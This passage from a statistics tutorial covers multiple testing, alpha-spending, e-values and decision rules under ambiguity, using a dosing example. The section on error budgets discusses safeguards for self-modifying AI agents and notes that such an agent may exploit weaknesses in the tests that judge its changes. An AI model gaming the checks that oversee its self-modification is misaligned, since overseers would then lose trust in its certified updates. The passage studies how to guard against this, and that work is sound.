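| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 10% | about 0.0016 | 1.5 | 15 | 9% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 5% | about 0.0004 | 0.3 | 7 | 4.5% |
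| Bonferroni | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 2 | 2% |

Any meaningful limit on the share of permitted actions that are harmful will also refuse most of the safe ones here, because safe actions are rare and their effects are only 1.9 standard errors above τ. Limiting the false discovery rate to 5% permits about three times as many safe actions as Bonferroni, but still refuses 93 of the 100. More data on each proposal would help far more than a different correction.

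A false discovery rate of 5% limits only the average share of harmful actions among those certified, so it allows for no harmful actions in 95% of runs and only harmful actions in the other 5%. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) describes a stricter criterion that limits the probability of the harmful share ever exceeding a set value. The false discovery rate guarantee also does not cover an action that the decision-maker picks from the certified list, because the unsafe actions may be those with the most attractive estimates. Controlling the false discovery rate suits large numbers of small, reversible actions, while family-wise control is appropriate when a single harmful action is unacceptable.

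Benjamini–Hochberg also requires independent tests or some forms of positive dependence. Tests of different actions that use the same records may not meet this condition. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version works under any dependence, but it divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 3.6 for 20 actions.

### Spreading an error budget over time

When proposals keep arriving, the decision-maker has to decide on each one before seeing the next. If one barely unsafe action is proposed every day, tests at the 5% level will certify about 18 such actions a year on average, whether or not the tests are independent. If they are independent, the probability of a year without a false certification is less than one in 100 million.

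The simplest remedy is alpha-spending, which divides a total error budget α among the tests in advance. An endless sequence of tests can share a finite budget if the levels shrink quickly enough. For example, test number t can have the level

α_t = α / (t(t + 1)).

With α = 5%, the first three levels are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and all the levels add up to 5%. The probability of ever certifying an unsafe action is therefore at most 5%, by the same addition of probabilities as in the Bonferroni correction.

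*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies such budgets to AI systems that modify themselves. The system adopts a change only if fresh data show an improvement at the current level. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their share of the budget, and restarting the system must not reset the count. Adopting every change that looked better on eight test tasks led to at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of 2,000 simulated sequences of 40 proposals. That figure includes changes with no effect, so it overstates how often the system became worse.

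Alpha-spending makes later tests very strict. To pass the hundredth test, an estimate has to be 4.42 standard errors above τ. An effect large enough to pass the first test 80% of the time would pass the hundredth about 5% of the time. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) calls this decline "alpha-death". About 3.5 times as many records would restore 80% power at the hundredth test. Less strict methods exist, but *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) notes that one of them, adaptive spending, needs independent p-values.

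A decision-maker who will settle for limiting the share of accepted actions that are harmful can regain some of the error budget. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) does this for AI agents that revise their own prompts, memory and tools. If the agent has accepted R updates, using an amount c of the budget gives the next test a level of c(R + 1). After nine acceptances, an amount of 0.001 gives a level of 1%.

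This limits the harmful share because each harmful update adds at most c to it on average. If the next update is harmful, the agent accepts it with probability at most c(R + 1). Once accepted, it is one of at least R + 1 accepted updates, so it adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the share. The charges never add up to more than the total budget, so the average harmful share stays within that budget too.

In tests on three benchmarks with two language models, an agent accepted every update with a higher validation score, and on average 45.6% of the accepted updates were actually worse. With Gao and colleagues' method, the figure was 2.8%. However, the method reuses validation examples, and its guarantee assumes that the user has allowed enough for the resulting bias.

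The method can also tolerate small losses. This helps useful updates pass, but the losses can add up. If each update may lower performance by up to 1 point, ten acceptable updates could lower it by nearly 10 points. To prevent this, a decision-maker could compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

These budgets assume that each test is valid given everything that happened before it. That assumption may fail when an agent proposes its own changes. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines published statistical methods for such an agent. It does not prove the combined system safe, because the agent may exploit weaknesses in the tests and its changes may alter the conditions under which the system judges it.

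### Checking until a test passes

Checking a single action repeatedly causes a similar problem. Suppose an action is barely unsafe, and the decision-maker recomputes the usual 95% lower bound as new records arrive and certifies the action as soon as the bound reaches τ. The probability of a false certification is about 8% with two equally spaced checks, 13% with five and 17% with ten, and it approaches 100% if the checking never stops.

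An ordinary bound has a 5% error probability only at a sample size fixed in advance, but here the decision-maker stops when chance has pushed the estimate up. The intersection rule does not protect against this, because its proof needs the true model's bound to be valid at the moment of action. If that bound certifies unsafe actions more than 5% of the time, the intersection rule can also exceed that error rate.

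Planning the checks in advance and dividing α among them restores the guarantee, but Wu and colleagues point out that repeating a failed test at the same level after adding more data does not.

### E-values

E-values, the measures of evidence from the discussion of multiverse analysis, let a decision-maker check the evidence as often as they like. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches 20. An e-value is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true.

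Suppose an action is acceptable only if it causes harm in less than 10% of uses, and the decision-maker tests it in a series of reversible trials. The e-value starts at 1. Each harmless trial multiplies it by 1.1, and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.1. If the harm rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the rate is higher, the average is less than 1.

After 32 harmless trials in a row, the e-value is 21.1 and the decision-maker can certify the action. If one trial causes harm, it takes 56 harmless ones to reach 20. The decision-maker can check the e-value after every trial and stop as soon as it reaches 20, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that it ever does so to 5% if the action is unacceptable. An ordinary test with a fixed number of trials needs 29 harmless trials in a row, so in this case being able to stop at any time requires only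 three more.

E-values are also easy to combine. Farzaneh and Simeone give the example of two independent studies of the same hypothesis with e-values of 7.3 and 8.7. Both are below 20, but their product is an e-value of about 63.5, which exceeds it. If the studies are not independent, the average of their e-values is still an e-value.

With rival causal models, the analyst can compute an e-value for each model and use the smallest. It cannot exceed the true model's e-value, so it is a valid e-value for the hypothesis that the action is unsafe. Suppose the smallest e-values for two actions are 30 and 25. Bonferroni at an overall 5% level requires 40 for each, so it certifies neither. Hartog and Lei instead use closed testing with averages. The two e-values and their average, 27.5, all exceed the 5% threshold of 20, so the analyst can certify both actions. The family-wise error rate is still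 at most 5%, however the two e-values depend on each other.

The e-BH procedure limits the false discovery rate among m actions to a target q. It certifies the k actions with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(kq). With 20 actions and q = 5%, an action certified alone needs an e-value of at least 400, while ten certified together each need at least 40. Unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, e-BH works under any dependence among the e-values.

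An adaptive version of Learn then Test uses e-values to collect data in rounds, mostly for the settings that look most promising. In Farzaneh and Simeone's simulation with 20 settings, it found half as many acceptable settings in about 150 rounds as random testing found in 2,000 rounds.

Hartog and Lei warn that when the sample size is fixed in advance, e-values can be much less powerful than the best p-values, and that better ways of combining e-values generally do not make up for this. For a normal estimate in the running example, the best e-value of the simplest kind reaches 20 only if the estimate is at least 0.98 (2.45 standard errors above zero), whereas the ordinary test requires 0.66. The ordinary bound is therefore the better choice for a decision-maker who will look at the records only once.

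## Rational choice when the models disagree

Even when the records determine the effect under each model without sampling error, the models can still disagree about whether to act. Economists call this ambiguity, because the decision-maker does not know which probabilities are right. Economists' theories of ambiguity apply here if each candidate model is treated as one probability distribution over outcomes.

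Every option, including doing nothing, then has an expected utility under each model, called its payoff below. E_k(f) is the payoff of option f under model k, and a pair of numbers gives an option's payoffs under two models. In the running example, if one unit of Y is worth one unit of utility, raising T has payoffs (−1, 2), with the confounder model first, and doing nothing has payoffs (0, 0).

### Four rules

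- **Bewley preferences:** f is better than g if E_k(f) > E_k(g) for every model k.
- **Justifiable preferences:** f is at least as good as g if E_k(f) ≥ E_k(g) for at least one model k.
- **Maxmin expected utility:** choose the option f with the highest value of min_k E_k(f), its payoff in the worst case.
- **Minimax regret:** choose the option f with the lowest value of max_k [max_g E_k(g) − E_k(f)]. The difference in brackets is the regret of f under model k, or how much more the best option would have paid if that model is true.

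The unanimity rule comes from *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), and the rule that needs only one supporting model comes from *Justifiable preferences* (Lehrer and Teper, 2011). Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) showed which assumptions about a person's preferences lead to maxmin.

### Inaction as the status quo

With a threshold of zero, the intersection rule acts only if acting is at least as good as not acting under every model. Apart from ties, this is Bewley's comparison. (For any other threshold, one can subtract τ from the payoffs of acting.)

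Bewley preferences alone do not settle the running example, because raising T is worse than doing nothing under one model and better under the other. Bewley therefore adds an assumption of inertia, that people keep the status quo unless an alternative is better. He says that rationality does not require inertia, since choosing an option that one cannot rank against the status quo would be just as rational.

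Justifiable preferences permit both options in the running example, since each is better under one model. The union rule goes further and selects the action, so it needs an extra assumption.

*Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2016) proves that a single set of distributions represents both kinds of preference, so they contain the same information. One may choose an option exactly when the alternative fails to be better under at least one distribution in the set. The intersection and union rules therefore differ only when the models disagree about whether an action is better than the status quo. In those cases, the intersection rule keeps the status quo and the union rule acts.

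The choice then depends heavily on what the status quo is. In one version of his theory, Bewley defines it as the plan the person was already following when a new option appeared, so it need not be inaction. Suppose one patient takes a low dose of the drug and another already takes a dose one unit higher. The intersection rule permits neither raising the first patient's dose nor lowering the second's, so the patients stay on different doses even though the models and the evidence are the same. If Z is a confounder, the rule keeps the first patient off a harmful dose but leaves the second patient on it.

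### When doing nothing is also dangerous

In the running example, doing nothing is safe under both models. Now suppose the patient is ill and may get worse without a change of dose, so the payoffs under the two models are (−1, 2.5) for acting and (−2, 3) for not acting. Acting is better by 1 under the first model and worse by 0.5 under the second.

| Rule | Acting (−1, 2), not acting (0, 0) | Acting (−1, 2.5), not acting (−2, 3) |
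|---|---|---|
| Bewley preferences | No ranking | No ranking |
| Intersection rule (not acting is the status quo) | Do not act | Do not act |
| Justifiable preferences | Either | Either |
| Union rule | Act | Act |
| Maxmin expected utility | Do not act | Act |
| Minimax regret | Act | Act |

In the second case, maxmin favors acting because the worst payoff is −1 with the action and −2 without it. Minimax regret also favors acting because the largest regret is 0.5 with the action and 1 without it.

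The intersection rule rejects the action because it uses only the effects, +1 and −0.5. The same effects could arise in a much safer situation, with payoffs of (1, −0.5) for acting and (0, 0) for not acting. There maxmin would also reject the action, because the worst payoff from acting is −0.5, compared with 0 from not acting. To use maxmin, a decision-maker therefore has to estimate what will happen without the action as well as the action's effect.

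This is easy to overlook if one assumes that inaction carries no risk. A doctor who compares a possible −1 from acting with an imagined zero for leaving the dose alone will refuse to act and expose the patient to a possible −2. If inaction has the same payoff under every model, this mistake does not arise, and maxmin agrees with the intersection rule except in ties, because the worst payoff of acting is above a fixed number exactly when all its payoffs are.

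An even more conservative rule accepts a new option only if its worst case is better than the best case of the status quo. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study this rule as a description of people who do not compare options scenario by scenario. The rule can reject an action that every model favours. If acting has payoffs of −1.5 under one model and 3.5 under another, and not acting has payoffs of −2 and 3, acting is better by 0.5 under both models. The rule still rejects it because its worst payoff, −1.5, is below the other option's best payoff, 3. An analyst applies the same rule by reporting separate ranges of outcomes with and without the action and refusing to act because the ranges overlap.

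### Transitivity and completeness

Bewley preferences are transitive. If f is better than g under every model, and g is better than h under every model, then f is better than h under every model. But they are incomplete, because they leave some pairs of options unranked.

Justifiable preferences are complete, because under any single model one of two options must be at least as good as the other. But they are not transitive. Suppose a decision-maker starts with (1, 1) and receives two offers in turn:

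1. Exchange (1, 1) for (−1, 3). The second model supports this, since 3 is more than 1.
2. Exchange (−1, 3) for (0, 0). The first model supports this, since 0 is more than −1.

Each exchange is an improvement under at least one model, but the decision-maker ends up with (0, 0), which is worse than (1, 1) under both. They would then pay half a unit to return to (1, 1), and the same two offers could be made again. Economists call this cycle a money pump.

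The union rule can do this in the running example, because it permits both raising and lowering the dose. If each change reduces the payoff by 0.1, a doctor who raises the dose and then lowers it again ends with payoffs of (−0.2, −0.2) instead of (0, 0).

Defenders of justifiable choice can reply that the decision-maker should consider all the options together. In Heller (2009), *Justifiable choice*, an option is acceptable only if it is the best available option according to at least one justification. If (1, 1), (−1, 3) and (0, 0) are all available, (1, 1) is best under the first model and (−1, 3) is best under the second, so (0, 0) is unacceptable. This solves the problem when the options are known in advance. When options arrive one at a time, the decision-maker must also remember those already given up and refuse any new option that is worse than an earlier one under every model.

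Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest a different change, which makes less plausible models meet a higher standard. A model supports f over g only if

E_k(f) ≥ E_k(g) + c_k,

where c_k is zero for the most plausible model and larger for less plausible ones. If c_k is 0 for the first model and 2.5 for the second, the exchange of (1, 1) for (−1, 3) no longer goes through, because the gain of 2 under the second model is too small. But if the offer were (−1, 5), the gain would be 4 and the bad sequence would be possible again.

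Bewley preferences could also lead to a money pump if people chose haphazardly between unranked options. Inertia prevents this. A decision-maker who holds (1, 1) refuses (−1, 3) because it is worse under the first model, so the sequence never starts. They accept only exchanges that are improvements under every model, so no series of exchanges can return them to where they began.

The usual complaint about Bewley preferences is that they leave too much undecided. Bewley accepts that they don't predict a person's decisions, and that two people with the same preferences may choose differently. But he argues that this indeterminacy may be a real feature of decisions under uncertainty, and that there seems to be no good reason to demand a complete ranking when the probabilities are unknown. This is a fair answer to an economist who wants to describe behaviour, but it is less help to a doctor who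 must give one of two doses when the patient may deteriorate under either.

### Objective and subjective rationality

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) addresses this problem with two preference relations instead of one. A choice is objectively rational if the decision-maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision-maker that it is wrong. The objective relation may be incomplete, but the subjective one has to rank every pair of options because the decision-maker eventually has to choose.

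They represent objective rationality by unanimity among the models and subjective rationality by maxmin. Two conditions connect them:

- **Consistency:** if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- **Caution:** if an uncertain option is not objectively at least as good as a certain one, the certain one is subjectively at least as good.

Here, an option is certain if it has the same payoff under every model. Given the standard assumptions about each relation, the two conditions hold exactly when unanimity and maxmin use the same set of models and the same utilities.

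A slightly stronger form of caution, in which the certain option is strictly better, makes it easy to see where the worst case comes from. Consider the action with payoffs (−1, 2.5), and ask which certain payoff is exactly as good:

1. Any certain payoff above −1 beats the action under the first model. The action is therefore not objectively at least as good, and by caution the decision-maker prefers the certain payoff.
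2. A certain payoff of −1 or less is no better than the action under either model. By consistency, the decision-maker finds the action at least as good.
3. The action is therefore worth exactly −1, its worst payoff.

By the same argument, not acting with payoffs (−2, 3) is worth −2, so the decision-maker acts.

When the models do not unanimously favour one action, the choice can be settled by caution, which favours an action whose outcome is certain, or by inertia, which favours the status quo. The two rules agree when the outcome of the status quo is certain. They may differ when the status quo is dangerous, because inertia still favours keeping it while caution may favour abandoning it.

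Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in the working-paper version of the article, compare the two relations to criminal and civil law. A criminal court convicts only if the evidence proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and otherwise acquits by default. A civil court has no such obvious default, so it has to decide between the parties even when the evidence is not fully convincing. By this analogy, the intersection rule suits decisions in which society has good reasons to treat inaction as the default, as it does with acquittal. Choosing between two doses for a patient who may get worse on either is more like a civil case.

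### Objections to maxmin

Many critics think it unreasonable to judge an option only by its worst case, as maxmin does. Suppose that under two candidate models, acting has payoffs (−1, 100) and not acting has (−0.9, 0). An agent following maxmin would not act, giving up a possible gain of 100 to avoid a possible extra loss of 0.1. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe maxmin as suitable for a game against a malevolent Nature that picks the model to hurt the player, but harmfulness is not usually what makes a causal model true.

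Gilboa and colleagues concede that caution is a demanding condition. Without it, the decision-maker can use all the models for objective comparisons but only some of them for the final choice. If only one model is used for the final choice, that choice maximises ordinary expected utility. They add that what counts as hard evidence is subjective, like the choice of a significance level. How extreme maxmin is therefore depends on the set of models, and the decision-maker can make it less extreme by excluding models with very low posterior probabilities.

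Maxmin also violates independence, the assumption that mixing two options with a third should not change how they rank. Suppose one drug has a payoff of 1 under the first model and 0 under the second, and another drug has the reverse. Maxmin values both at zero. But treating half the patients with each drug gives an average of 0.5 under both models, so maxmin prefers the mixture to either drug alone, which expected utility would never do. Here the violation is easy to defend, because the mixture protects against choosing the wrong model.

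More seriously, the rule's recommendation can reverse when new information arrives, as Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) point out in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*. In their setting, a government follows a panel of experts when they are unanimous and otherwise uses maxmin. The following version of their climate example shows how a reversal can happen.

The experts agree that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide has a one-third chance of being low. Their estimates of the chance that it is medium range from one sixth to one half, and the remaining probability is that it is high. Policy A succeeds if sensitivity is low or high, and policy B succeeds if it is medium or high. The government will soon learn whether sensitivity is high.

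| Lowest probability of success | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 67% |
| After learning that sensitivity is not high | 40% | 33% |
| Today, with the enlarged panel | 50% | 44% |

The government chooses B today. If it then learns that sensitivity is not high, it prefers A and regrets its choice. If it learns that sensitivity is high, it has no reason to prefer B either, because both policies succeed.

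Bastianello and colleagues remove the inconsistency by adding experts to the panel. Each new expert takes the probability of each piece of news from one original expert and the probabilities after that news from the same expert or another. In the example, this lowers the worst case for B to 44%, so the government chooses A from the start.

The repair has two drawbacks. One of the new experts puts the chance of low sensitivity at 56%, although every original expert put it at one third. The larger panel also reaches unanimity less often, because each new expert can prevent it.

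### Regret and the list of options

When the only options are to act or not to act, acting can cause regret only under a model in which the action does harm, and not acting only under a model in which it does good. Minimax regret therefore means acting if the largest possible gain exceeds the largest possible loss. In the running example, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1, so the decision is to act, which does harm if Z is a confounder. Minimax regret balances the two possible mistakes but does not limit false certifications.

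The main objection is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. An example is the case in which acting has payoffs (−1, 2.5), not acting has payoffs (−2, 3), and a third option with payoffs (−6, 6) is added.

| Option | Payoffs | Largest regret with two options | Largest regret with three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | (−1, 2.5) | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Do not act | (−2, 3) | 1 | 3 |
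| Third option | (−6, 6) | | 5 |

The third option raises the best available payoff under the second model from 3 to 6. Both original options now fall well short of that payoff, but not acting comes closer to it than acting does. The decision therefore changes from acting to not acting, even though the third option has the largest regret of the three and adding it gives no evidence about which model is true.

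Minimax regret is easy to manipulate because it depends on which options are listed. Someone who wants to block an action could add a reckless alternative. A defender can consistently say that regret measures missed opportunities, so it ought to depend on which opportunities exist. Even so, a decision-maker who uses the rule should at least settle the list of options before anyone calculates the payoffs.

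### Unanimity within a group of models

Lehrer and Teper also propose a rule between unanimity and a single supporting model. The decision-maker puts the models into groups and accepts an option if at least one group supports it unanimously. In the notation of Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, who call these generalised Bewley preferences, f is at least as good as g if

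max_G min_{k in G} [E_k(f) − E_k(g)] ≥ 0,

where G stands for a group of models. If all the models form one group, this is the unanimity rule. If every model is a group of its own, it is the rule for justifiable preferences. The earlier rule of acting when any two of three models certify the action has the same form, with each pair of models as a group.

Suppose there are four models in two groups, perhaps from two research teams, and compare two actions with doing nothing:

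| | Effects in group 1 | Effects in group 2 | Does one group support it unanimously? | Does every group contain a supporter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | +1, +2 | −1, −3 | Yes | No |
| Action B | +1, −0.5 | −1, +3 | No | Yes |

The rule permits action A because A is better than doing nothing under every model in group 1. It also permits doing nothing instead of A, because the reverse is true in group 2. For action B, neither group is unanimous in either direction, so the rule does not rank B against doing nothing. Generalised Bewley preferences can therefore be both intransitive and incomplete, which is the obvious objection to them. The result also depends on how the decision-maker forms the groups. If only one group contains the true model, the rule can permit a harmful action on the basis of the other, so the intersection rule's guarantee holds only if the true model belongs to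 every group.

Nakamura and Yanagita show how to recover part of what is missing by also asking the question in the table's last column. Accepting an option when the answer to either question is yes makes the preferences complete and permits both A and B. Requiring a yes to both permits neither, and gives the following limited form of transitivity. If one certain payoff is at least as good as an uncertain option, and that option is at least as good as a second certain payoff, then the first payoff is at least as good as the second. This rules out the sequence from (1, 1) through (−1, 3) to (0, 0), which starts and ends with certain payoffs.

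To get both properties, the decision-maker can average the two comparisons. For action B, the smallest effects in the two groups are −0.5 and −1, the larger of which is −0.5. The largest effects are +1 and +3, the smaller of which is +1. The average of −0.5 and +1 is 0.25, which is above zero, so under this version the decision-maker prefers B to doing nothing.

If all the models are in one group, the average is halfway between the smallest and the largest effect. It is positive when the largest possible gain exceeds the largest possible loss, so for a choice between acting and not acting, this version leads to the same choice as minimax regret. In the running example, the average is +0.5, halfway between −1 and +2, which means raising T.
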